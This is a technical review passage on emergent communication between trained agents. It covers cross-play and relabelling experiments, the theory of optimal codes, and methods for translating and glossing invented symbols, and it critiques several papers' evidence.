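Chauhan and Bera ran this test on an unusually large scale. They built three simulated tasks, or arenas, that differ in how strongly the agents' bodies affect each other. In each arena, one agent could see a variable with four possible values, such as the sector containing the goal, and the other had to act on that value without seeing it.

In one of the three arenas, the aerial observer and its ground vehicle cannot touch each other. In another, the pair of humanoids carries a box by fixed handles. In the third, two robot arms hold a bar by friction and carry it to a target that only one of them can see. The researchers removed the bar's position and movement from the other arm's observations.

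Chauhan and Bera compared learned codes with a scripted sender that always sent the same symbol for the same hidden value. Every sender had four symbols, or 2 bits, per decision, and each condition had 25 runs.

| Arena | Scripted symbols | Learned symbols | No messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observer and vehicle | 99.9% | 98.3% | 0% |
| Two arms, one bar | 93.6% | 56.2% | 49.4% |
| Two humanoids, one box | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |

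The 0% is a poor baseline because vehicles trained without messages learned to stand still. A fairer baseline is the scripted driver that guessed a sector and succeeded 24.2% of the time.

Chauhan and Bera analysed the meaning of the symbols only for the observer and vehicle. Each run had its own lookup table, so the gains in best-guess accuracy can be averaged across runs. With 48 episodes, the average gain was 17.6 percentage points for the goal's sector (95% interval 14.1 to 21.3), 16.7 for the direction in which the vehicle had to steer (13.7 to 19.7), 5.8 for whether to turn left or right, 2.1 for distance and 1.1 for elapsed time.

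In self-play, the pairs succeeded 98.0% of the time. Chauhan and Bera then tried all 600 ordered combinations of an observer from one run and a vehicle from another, and success fell to 14.4%. This is lower than the scripted driver achieved by guessing, so receiving symbols from another run's observer may have been worse than receiving none, as in Wu and Xiao's task.

Relabelling closed little of the gap between cross-play and self-play. The best single relabelling for each combination recovered 17.3% of the gap, for a success rate of about 29%. A relabelling that could change with the context recovered 14.7%. The upper end of the 95% interval for the single relabelling is 22.6%, so at least 77% of the gap remained.

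Some of that 17.3% recovery was probably not due to shared meaning. When Chauhan and Bera shuffled the data to destroy any real correspondence, relabelling still recovered 8.6% of the gap (3.9% to 13.7%). They suggest that relabelling sometimes helps just by replacing rarely used symbols with common ones.

The bound applies to the relabellings that the researchers constructed by matching symbol use between runs. Because there are only four symbols, an investigator could try all 24 relabellings in play, choose the best for each combination, and measure its success in new episodes. This would show whether the matching procedure missed a good relabelling.

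The decoders gave similar results. Within a run, they were right 53.5% of the time, against a majority rate of 44.5%. On other runs, they were right 27.1% of the time before relabelling and 41.6% afterwards. This rise of 14.5 points may not reflect common structure, because pairing each run's most common symbols would bring a decoder close to the majority rate even if the meanings had nothing in common. A shuffled control for the decoder would help to settle this.

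Within a run, the decoder gains 9 points, about half the 17.6 points in the feature analysis, although both concern the sector. The larger gain may be inflated because it comes from a lookup table scored on the same episodes that produced it, and such a table can never do worse than the majority guess. The smaller figure is the safer estimate of how much a reader could learn about the sector from the symbol.

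### What theory predicts about separate runs

Chauhan and Bera also proved theorems about the best possible codes when a channel has limited capacity. According to one, an optimal message depends only on the receiver's advantage, meaning how much better some of the receiver's actions are than others. If the driver must leave through the same door whether the goal is north or east, an optimal scout needn't distinguish the two until the driver is outside.

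In a small example solved exactly, the best code earned 1.0 and a code designed to reconstruct the state earned 0.9064. Communication was worth 0.20 in total, so the second code lost 47% of that value. The percentage is specific to this example.

Chauhan and Bera expected from this theorem that the learned symbols would track steering and not the fixed name of the sector, but the measured gains for the two are nearly equal. They describe the mixture as consistent with the theorem, but it hardly confirms the prediction. The theorem concerns optimal codes, and the learned codes may not be optimal. The two features are also correlated, so a code for either one would show gains on both.

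Another theorem gives conditions under which all optimal codes are relabellings of each other. The channel must be too narrow to allow the best possible performance, the tasks must be varied enough for the distinctions to matter, and no two ways of dividing the states may be equally good. The relabelling may also vary with information that both agents share. For example, a scout could swap A and B after the tenth step, and a driver that knew the time and the rule would lose no information. Applying a single relabelling to the whole episode would then make a working code look unreadable, so Chauhan and Bera also tried relabellings that depend on context.

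Ties between divisions make it hard to compare meanings across runs, because two runs can both be optimal and still divide the states differently. When the researchers enumerated every code for a small problem, all the best codes with two symbols were relabellings of one another. With three symbols, two different divisions tied for best, and with four, only one division was best. Skyrms's game with three states and two symbols also has ties, because all three ways of choosing which two states share a symbol succeed equally often.

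The observer and vehicle could not provide a fair test of this theorem. Chauhan and Bera split the episodes into four contexts, but most episodes succeeded and ended before reaching the later contexts. They had an average of about 1,270, 485, 9 and 2 steps to work out the four relabellings, so the last two were mostly noise. They conclude that their results don't count against the theorem.

The channel may also have been too wide. The theorem requires the channel's limit to restrict performance, and there is little sign that 2 bits did. The scripted sender succeeded 99.9% of the time with 2 bits and 100% of the time without the limit.

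### How many runs are enough

With 8 runs, the context-dependent relabelling did 0.5 percentage points better in cross-play than the single relabelling, with an interval from −4.5 to 4.7. Chauhan and Bera reported that this result was inconclusive. With 25 runs, the context-dependent relabelling did 2.2 points worse, with an interval from −4.3 to −0.1. The earlier interval included −2.2, so the two results are consistent, but a reader relying only on the first estimate would have got the direction wrong.

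These combinations reuse the same agents, as Wu and Xiao's 90 do, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent combinations would. Eight runs give 56 ordered combinations and 25 give 600. If all the combinations were independent, increasing the runs from 8 to 25 should have narrowed the interval by a factor of 3.3. It narrowed by a factor of 2.2, closer to the 1.8 expected from the number of runs. Chauhan and Bera calculated the intervals by resampling runs, which accounts for the overlap.

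A small number of runs also limits claims about what usually happens. If a symbol for "north" appears in all three of three runs, the share of runs that develop one could still be as low as 37%, at 95% confidence. Finding it in ten out of ten runs would raise that limit to 74%, and in 25 out of 25 to 89%.

An average can hide a split between successful and failed runs. With the two arms, learned communication succeeded 56.2% of the time on average, but most runs were well above or below that figure. The middle half of the runs averaged 48.2%. Chauhan and Bera therefore plotted every run. When runs split this way, an investigator should analyse the codes of successful and failed runs separately and report how many runs fell into each group.

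A successful run doesn't prove that the code is meaningful, either. Pairs without messages fell into the same two clusters, and only a few more runs landed in the upper cluster with the learned channel. The difference of 6.8 points was not statistically significant (p = 0.40). Each successful run therefore needs its own test of whether the receiver uses the symbols.

The failures seem to occur because a code is hard to find. Chauhan and Bera restarted training with agents that had already learned to follow the scripted symbols, but this time the sender had to learn its own. Success rose to 85.7%. Of the 25 runs, 16 improved, 2 got worse and 7 stayed level. These agents also inherited motor skills and had twice as much training in total, so the trained listener alone doesn't explain the size of the improvement. Still, the result shows that four symbols were enough for a learned code to work.

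### Stability within a run

Repeating a measurement on the same trained system can appear to test stability without doing so. Liu (2026), in *Probing the Latent World*, added a component that converts a video model's internal activity into one of eight symbols. After training, Liu passed each test video through the system 20 times and measured how often the video's most common symbol matched the one from the first pass. The score was 1.000, above the required 0.95.

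The score had to be 1.000 because the video model was fixed and the conversion involved no randomness, which meant the same input always gave the same output. Liu calls the result a mathematical certainty and uses it only to check that no randomness remained in the system. It can't show that a symbol has a stable meaning, because a system that gave every video the same symbol would also score 1.000. Liu's system was not far from that, since one symbol was the most common in all five categories of video.

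Archery videos received the same dominant symbol in two separate comparisons, which Liu treats as stronger evidence. But if the comparisons used the same clips, this result was also guaranteed. A test that could fail would be to retrain the symbol component from several random starts, match the symbols across runs, and check whether archery and bowling still differ in the same way.

Agents can also change how they use symbols during a single run. Kondylidis and colleagues trained groups of three agents together in the game with red and green states. The groups used an average of 4.9 symbols after 100 episodes, 3.7 after 500 and 2.1 after 10,000. An investigator who stopped at 500 would have found synonyms that later mostly disappeared. Chauhan and Bera similarly discarded all measurements from before the end of training, because a channel that looked like a failure at 38% success could later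 reach 98%.

Investigators can measure this drift using saved copies of the agents. They give an earlier and a later copy of the sender the same states and calculate the agreement between the copies' symbols without relabelling, since names should stay fixed within a run. If agreement is low but relabelling restores it, the symbols have swapped uses. If relabelling doesn't help, the sender has changed how it divides the states.

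### Agents that learn to read strangers

Some training methods prevent fixed names from forming. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (Cope and Schoots, 2021) uses a game with a teacher and a student. Both first see the same three items, one at a time, and the teacher sends one of five symbols for each. The teacher alone then sees one of the items again and sends a symbol so that the student can identify it.

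Six agents that trained normally scored perfectly when paired with themselves but only 39% with agents they had not trained with, where guessing would give 33%. They had memorised a fixed code and ignored the demonstration. Cope and Schoots then relabelled the symbols at random in every training episode, so no fixed code could work. Agents trained this way scored 96% with unfamiliar partners. Randomly changing individual symbols during an episode, with a training objective that rewarded agents for following the demonstrated code, gave 98%.

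The student reads each symbol according to the demonstration it has just seen, so a table pooled over episodes can make its responses look random. The investigator has to compare the final symbol with the one sent earlier in the same episode. When the researchers imposed random codes on the demonstration, teachers trained with relabelling did not adapt their final message, but those trained with changing symbols usually did. A teacher trained with relabelling can therefore keep a fixed code of its own while the student learns to read any code.

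Relabelling every symbol is a form of other-play, Hu and colleagues' method for training agents to work with strangers. Other-play pairs an agent with randomly relabelled versions of its partner, so the agent learns to avoid conventions that depend on arbitrary names. In the lever game, other-play agents choose the lever that gives a reward of 0.9, because it is the only lever with a unique reward.

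Names become less arbitrary if the symbols differ in some way that agents in both runs can detect. In *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication*, Bullard, Kiela and colleagues (2021) studied channels where messages take effort to send, as when robots signal by moving their limbs, and where the sender needs to express some things more often than others. Agents from independent runs could then match low-effort messages with common meanings. Without such differences, agents still need something to coordinate on after arbitrary conventions are removed. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) addresses this problem by giving them a signal of shared attention.

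Language models also invent different notations in different runs. In *When LLMs Develop Languages*, Pei, Huang and Wang (2026) had models design compact symbol systems for reasoning and kept the versions that gave correct answers in few tokens (the units of text a model produces). Runs with five different random seeds produced different symbols but performed similarly. On one broad set of exam questions, Qwen3-8B averaged 60.6% correct and 98 tokens per answer, with standard deviations between seeds of 0.4 percentage points and 14 tokens.

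Pei and colleagues did not match symbols across the five systems, so similar scores don't show that the systems made the same distinctions under different names. They did give Qwen3-8B the notation that a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, had invented. Its accuracy on difficult science questions was 42.1% with that notation, compared with 47.7% with its own. The smaller model's notation may have been worse, so the drop can't be attributed to misunderstanding alone.

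This loss is still much smaller than the loss for Chauhan and Bera's vehicles when they received symbols from an agent they hadn't trained with. The language models had two advantages. They had already learned human language and mathematical notation, and the model reading the symbols always had a written description of them and their rules.

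## Putting a symbol's meaning into words

People who work with trained agents usually want a gloss, a short description in ordinary words such as "the goal is behind you", rather than a table of probabilities. To write one, an investigator chooses a set of states that roughly matches the posteriors and finds a phrase for it. The phrase usually covers more than the investigator measured. A log might show only that the goal was more than 90 degrees from straight ahead in 70% of the symbol's uses, but "behind you" applies at any distance and in any building, and some readers will also take it as advice to turn round.

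### A gloss for the scout's symbol C

In the log of 1,000 episodes, the scout sent C 150 times. The goal was in the south in 57% of those episodes, in the west in 27%, and in the north or east in the rest. The obvious gloss, "south", is therefore wrong in 43% of uses, while "south or west" is wrong in only 17%. The broader gloss also describes the scout's habits well, since the scout sends C or its synonym D for 83% of goals in those two sectors and for only 7% of the others.

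We can measure how much of the posterior each gloss preserves. A reader who knew only that C meant "south", and that this was right 57% of the time, would have to spread the other 43% over the remaining sectors in proportion to their base rates. The reader would then give the west a probability of 5%, but the true figure is 27%. The information lost is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true posterior and the reader's estimate. C shifts the probabilities by 0.90 bits from the base rates, so a reader could lose at most 0.90 bits.

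| Gloss for C | Share of uses where it is right | Information lost |
|---|---|---|
| South | 57% | 0.43 bits |
| South or west | 83% | 0.01 bits |
| Not north | 93% | 0.48 bits |

"Not north" is right most often and loses the most, because 60% of all goals are not in the north anyway.

In "south or west, but probably south", the words "probably south" describe this world rather than the scout. If north and west exchanged base rates, west would become the likelier sector after a C.

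### Choosing the words too late

An investigator who chooses a label after seeing the results has many to choose from. Four sectors allow 14 sets that include at least one sector but not all four, and more features multiply the options. Suppose a symbol occurs ten times at random, and the investigator has a list of 20 independent yes-or-no features, each true half of the time. The chance that at least one feature is true in nine or more of the ten uses is 19%. If the investigator would also accept "not X" as a label, the chance rises to 35%. A shuffle test can correct for this, but only if it includes every label the investigator would have accepted.

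Examples can mislead in the same way. The log contains 85 episodes in which C accompanied a southern goal, so a paper could print five of them and call C the word for "south", but five uses of C drawn at random would all have southern goals only about 6% of the time. Authors should draw their examples at random and say so, or print the whole row of the table.

### Translation by matching beliefs

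Andreas and colleagues took their words from people who had played the same games as the agents, rather than choosing the words themselves. The agents exchanged lists of 64 numbers. Nobody speaks both this code and English, so there were no paired texts to learn from. The researchers instead treated two messages as equivalent if they would give a listener the same belief about the speaker's state. This belief is the posterior P(s|m,x), where s is the speaker's state, m is the message and x is the listener's own view.

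To compare an agent's message m with a human phrase w, they calculated

q(m,w) = average of D(P(s|m,x) ‖ P(s|w,x))

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The average gives most weight to situations in which speakers would be likely to use both m and w. The translation of m is the phrase with the smallest q. The agent's probabilities come from its network. For the people, the researchers trained a small network to predict which common phrase a player would use in each situation.

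Suppose people played the scout's part on a map with north at the top, and these were three of their phrases:

| Phrase | P(north), P(east), P(south), P(west) | Divergence from C |
|---|---|---|
| "down" | 0.02, 0.03, 0.90, 0.05 | 0.56 bits |
| "lower left" | 0.05, 0.05, 0.55, 0.35 | 0.05 bits |
| "hurry" | 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.90 bits |

Of these, "lower left" is the best translation of C. A more conventional method, which Andreas and colleagues call direct translation, picks the phrase that people use most often in the situations where the agent sends the message. If people said "hurry" in 60% of episodes regardless of the goal, this method would translate C as "hurry", and the listener would learn nothing about the sector.

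Matching beliefs can conflict with getting the listener to do the right thing. Andreas and colleagues illustrate this with three shapes: a large one with few sides, a large hexagon, and a small one with many sides. A speaker names a shape, and the listener must pull a lever for "large" or "small". One language has a name for each shape, and the other has only "few" and "many". "Many" is the better translation of "hexagon" for giving the listener an accurate belief. But only "few" guarantees that the listener pulls the lever for "large", even though it describes the shape falsely. The researchers chose to match beliefs because they wanted people to understand the agents as well as cooperate with them.

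The scout's C raises the same issue. If the driver always goes south after a C, translating C as "go south" preserves the action, but a person who hears it will not learn that the goal is in the west a quarter of the time.

### How much reward a translation can lose

Andreas and colleagues proved that matching beliefs also limits how much translation can hurt performance. The theorem covers a listener who always picks the act with the highest expected reward, in a game where rewards lie between 0 and 1. If q is at most D, measured in nats, the translation lowers the expected reward by at most √(2D).

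The proof uses the total variation distance δ, the largest difference between the probabilities that two beliefs give to the same event. Pinsker's inequality implies that δ is at most √(D/2) on average. Replacing one belief with the other changes the expected reward of any act by at most δ. The listener chooses the best act under the translated belief, but the act's actual expected reward depends on the original belief. Comparing this act with the best act under the original belief therefore takes two replacements, so the listener loses at most 2δ in expected reward, which is at most √(2D) on average.

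This is a worst-case limit, and it is often loose. For "lower left" the limit is 0.26, but a driver who heads for the most likely sector would go south either way and lose nothing. Once D reaches 0.5 nats (0.72 bits), the limit is 1, the whole reward. In the example with shapes, "many" leaves the hexagon with a probability of one half, so D is 0.69 nats and the theorem gives no guarantee. A listener who always pulled the "small" lever on hearing "many" would lose the whole reward whenever the shape was the hexagon.

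### What happened in the experiments

Andreas and colleagues tested the method on three games. In two of them, the speaker had to identify one of two colours or one of two bird photographs. In the third, two drivers who couldn't see each other had to reach their goals without colliding. People played 382 driving games using messages of one to three words, and the researchers kept 100 games for testing.

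In the main test, listeners guessed which of two states the speaker had been in, so chance was 50%. The last column shows how well listeners did with untranslated messages from speakers of their own kind.

| Game and direction | Random translation | Direct | Belief matching | Own language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours, agent to person | 50% | 72% | 86% | 83% |
| Colours, person to agent | 50% | 70% | 73% | 100% |
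| Birds, agent to person | 50% | 57% | 75% | 77% |
| Birds, person to agent | 50% | 55% | 60% | 95% |
| Driving, agent to person | 50% | 45% | 57% | 77% |
| Driving, person to agent | 50% | 45% | 61% | 85% |

Belief matching was the best translation method in every row. But the listener standing in for a person was a simple statistical model, which agreed with real people's judgments 83% of the time for colours and 77% for birds and driving. The driving scores were only slightly above chance, so even the best available phrase often conveyed little of the agent's message. The method always returns some phrase, so each translation should be reported with its value of q.

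In the driving game, the researchers also paired an agent with recordings of human players and translated the players' messages for it. Average reward was 1.54 with belief matching, 1.49 with direct translation and 1.35 with random translation, compared with 1.93 for two agents using their own code. Pairs completed 67% of games with either belief matching or direct translation, and 64% with random translation. Since they finished most games even when the translations were random, the completion rate is weak evidence about translation quality.

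A phrase can match a message in every logged situation and still differ from it in others. *Analogs of Linguistic Structure in Deep Representations*, a 2017 follow-up, addresses this by comparing truth conditions. It works out what a human expression would pick out in the original task and in other possible tasks, and does the same for the network's message. This can separate glosses such as "blue" and "blue circle" that fit the original scene equally well.

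### Rules for messages of several symbols

When a message contains several symbols, the investigator also has to find out which parts carry meaning. The algorithm in *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* does this in four steps:

1. Group the pictures by the value of one attribute, such as the first shape, and collect the messages for each group.
2. Within each group, find the positions where every message has the same symbol.
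3. If several positions vary together, record their symbols as a combination.
4. Discard positions where the symbol is the same in all groups.

The remaining patterns become rules that link symbols to attributes. The researchers tried the algorithm on drawings of two shapes, which could be of five kinds and in four relative positions. They trained ten speakers with each of three methods of processing the images. The algorithm found 6 rules for every speaker trained with the first method, 8 with the second and 10 with the third. Listeners picked the right picture 24%, 36% and 27% of the time, respectively, so the codes with the most rules were not the most successful.

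In the code with 6 rules, seven of the ten positions never changed. The other three followed patterns such as these:

| Drawing | Pattern in the three positions |
|---|---|
| Two empty circles | 12, any, any |
| Two filled squares | any, any, 10 |
| Two filled circles | any, 10, 10 |
| One filled square and one filled circle | 10, 10, 10 |

These rules are better for predicting a message from a picture than a picture from a message, because 10-10-10 fits the last three rows.

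Because no rule covered the relative position of the shapes, the paper concludes that the messages didn't convey it. But the algorithm could miss a symbol that accompanied one position 95% of the time, because that symbol would not count as constant. To make the search less strict, the researchers dropped any message that made up less than 15% of the total for its combination of shapes and position, so "always" in a rule means "in all the common messages".

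The algorithm found more rules for the photographs than for the drawings, although the photographs' messages barely reflected the listed attributes. The correlation between differences in messages and differences in attributes, known as topographic similarity, was close to zero for the photographs and 0.13 to 0.24 for the drawings. A useful control would be to shuffle the messages among the photographs and count the rules the algorithm still finds.

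### A dictionary tested on the receiver

Lipinski, Sobey and colleagues (2024), in *Speaking Your Language*, went further and tested their glosses on the receiver. Their sender saw five numbers from a longer sequence, with one hidden. The receiver saw the whole sequence and had to pick the hidden number from five options. Since the sender couldn't see that number, it had to describe the number's position relative to its neighbours. Each message had three symbols from a set of 26. All 16 pairs of agents exceeded 98% accuracy.

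To build a dictionary, the researchers used normalised pointwise mutual information, which is the logarithm of the lift on a fixed scale:

NPMI(m,f) = log(P(m,f) / (P(m) × P(f))) / −log P(m,f)

The score is 1 if the message part m and the feature f always occur together, 0 if they are independent, and −1 if they never occur together. The researchers calculated it for whole messages and for parts of messages. When a pair of symbols tended to occur with a particular number, the researchers checked whether the remaining symbol tended to occur with that number's position. In one code, for example, 0-2 stood for the number 18, and a 7 in front of it gave the number's position.

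They then generated new sequences that the dictionary could describe, wrote messages from the dictionary, and sent them to the receiver. Chance was 20%.

| Type of message | Average accuracy | Best pair |
|---|---|---|
| Whole message for a place near either end of the sequence | 90% | 94% |
| Whole message for a number and its position | 36% | 37% |
| Separate part for the number only | 22% | 28% |
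| Separate parts for number and position | 30% | 78% |

The first type passes easily, but it covers situations that made up only 1–2% of the data. The paper's abstract cites the 78% as confirmation that the interpretation succeeded, but that figure comes from the best pair. The average for the same type of message was 30%, with a standard deviation of 21 points. The agents themselves were right more than 98% of the time, so the dictionary misses most of what their messages conveyed. These averages may also be slightly high, because Lipinski and colleagues chose the dictionary's thresholds to maximise translation accuracy.

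The paper also explains the symbol 7 in two opposite ways. In the text, it means that the hidden number is two places to the right of the named one, but in the sample dictionary, the named number is two places to the right of the hidden one. Both readings look equally plausible to a reader, but sending 7-0-2 to the receiver in new sequences would show which is correct.

### Extracting units of form and meaning

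Linguists call the smallest meaningful pieces of a language morphemes. In *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language*, Boldt and Mortensen (2025) search for them in invented codes with an algorithm that repeats three steps. It counts how often each sequence of symbols occurs with each combination of features, selects the pair with the highest mutual information, and removes that pair's joint occurrences from the log.

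Suppose the messages are *s* for a square, *st* for a square with a cross, and *ct* for a circle with a cross. After the algorithm matches *t* with "cross" and removes both, it is left with *s*, *s* and *c* for a square, a square and a circle. Removing each matched pair keeps the algorithm from crediting a later pair with what an earlier one already explains.

Nobody knows the true units of an invented code, so Boldt and Mortensen tested the algorithm on artificial languages whose units they had set. It recovered the units better than the alignment methods from machine translation did. It did worse with small logs, overlapping units, and units that combined several meanings. They also ran it on captions for photographs, using the labelled objects in each photograph as the meanings. The algorithm matched both "bike" and "bicycle" with bicycles, but further down its list it matched "bride"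 with a dining table and a tie. Anyone who knows English can reject that entry, but an equally bad entry for an invented code would be hard to spot.

In a game with 256 possible objects (four attributes with four values each), the algorithm extracted 223 units. Weighted by frequency, these were equivalent to about 112 equally common units. A dictionary this long doesn't simplify the code much. The earliest entries are the most reliable, so an investigator could keep only those, stopping when further entries no longer improve predictions of new messages.

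A list of units describes what the sender does, but the receiver may still treat each message as an indivisible whole. *Information and Meaning in the Evolution of Compositional Signals* (LaCroix, 2022) argues that this is true of the receiver in a standard model. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (Freeborn, 2025) explains the argument with an example about a professor's clothes. One sender reports "dress" or "suit", another reports "red" or "blue", and a receiver learns the right act for each of the four pairs. The second sender then replaces "red" with an unfamiliar word, "rouge". A receiver that understood the parts would still learn from "dress" that the professor was not wearing a suit. The standard receiver learns nothing from "dress, rouge" because it has stored responses only to complete pairs.

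Each complete message carries 2 bits, and half of the messages now include the new word. A receiver that understood the parts would lose 1 bit in each of those messages, or half a bit on average, but the standard receiver loses a full bit on average. Freeborn also built a receiver that learns a response to each part and combines them, and it lost only about half a bit in simulation. Investigators can apply the same test to trained agents. If a receiver doesn't respond to the symbol glossed as "dress" when it appears beside an unfamiliar symbol or in a new combination, the gloss describes how the sender uses the symbol but not how the receiver does. A neural network may respond unpredictably to a symbol that was absent from its training, so new combinations of familiar symbols are the safer test.

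### A claim of shared meaning

Liu (2025), in *AI Mother Tongue*, claims that agents with a shared list of codes spontaneously come to agree on what the codes mean. Two agents each saw a picture of a digit and chose a sequence of codes in a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player cooperates or defects. Their joint reward levelled off within about 200 of 10,000 rounds, and after that they used mostly the same sequence.

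A fixed rule, rather than the agents, established the link between codes and actions. It turned any sequence into "cooperate" if its first code came from the lower half of the list, and into "defect" otherwise. Liu reports that an analysis of codes and behaviour confirms that the codes carry intentions, but this rule guaranteed a correlation between codes and actions. The agents also shared the list by design, and their training included terms for predicting each other's codes and intentions.

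The agents had little reason to describe anything, because they learned from their joint reward and cooperation maximized it whatever the digits were. The joint reward was 8 or 10 if both cooperated, 3 or 4 if one defected, and 0 if both defected. The main evidence of convergence is that one sequence came to dominate, but a sender that always uses the same sequence conveys no information about what it sees.

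Liu suggests that the sequence 10-15 could mean "feigning defection to ultimately cooperate" and that 20-33 might mean waiting before deciding to cooperate. But each sequence produces a single action and then the round ends, so the agents can't feign or wait. These interpretations are speculation, as Liu's wording indicates, and frequencies and rewards can't support them. Evidence of shared meaning would require a game in which one agent's best action depends on something only the other can see. The investigator could then change the message and check whether the action changes to match.

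### Testing a gloss on new episodes

A gloss should let someone predict something its author hasn't yet seen. The investigator writes down the gloss, the rival glosses, and the result expected under each before recording new episodes.

For the scout's C, this takes very little data. If C means "south" and its errors follow the base rates, about 1 in 20 new uses should accompany a western goal, compared with about 5 in 20 if it means "south or west". Changing the base rates is a harder test. If north and west swap base rates and the scout's habits stay the same, "south" should be right for only 32% of Cs and "south or west" for 93%.

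New episodes that closely resemble the old ones mainly show whether the original counts were reliable. To justify the wider implications of a phrase such as "behind you", the investigator has to vary the conditions it should not depend on, by testing it in unfamiliar buildings, at new distances and with the driver facing other ways. Someone who has the gloss but has never seen the log can make the predictions, so that the author can't stretch the wording to fit the results.

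To test the receiver, the investigator has to send it the symbol. Suppose the investigator sends C while the goal is out of sight and lets the driver search the south without finding anything. A driver that reads C as "south or west" should try the west next. If the driver instead tries the other sectors in no particular order, "south" is the better gloss for the driver, even though "south or west" describes the scout's use of C. An investigator who rewords a gloss after seeing these results needs to test the new wording on fresh episodes.
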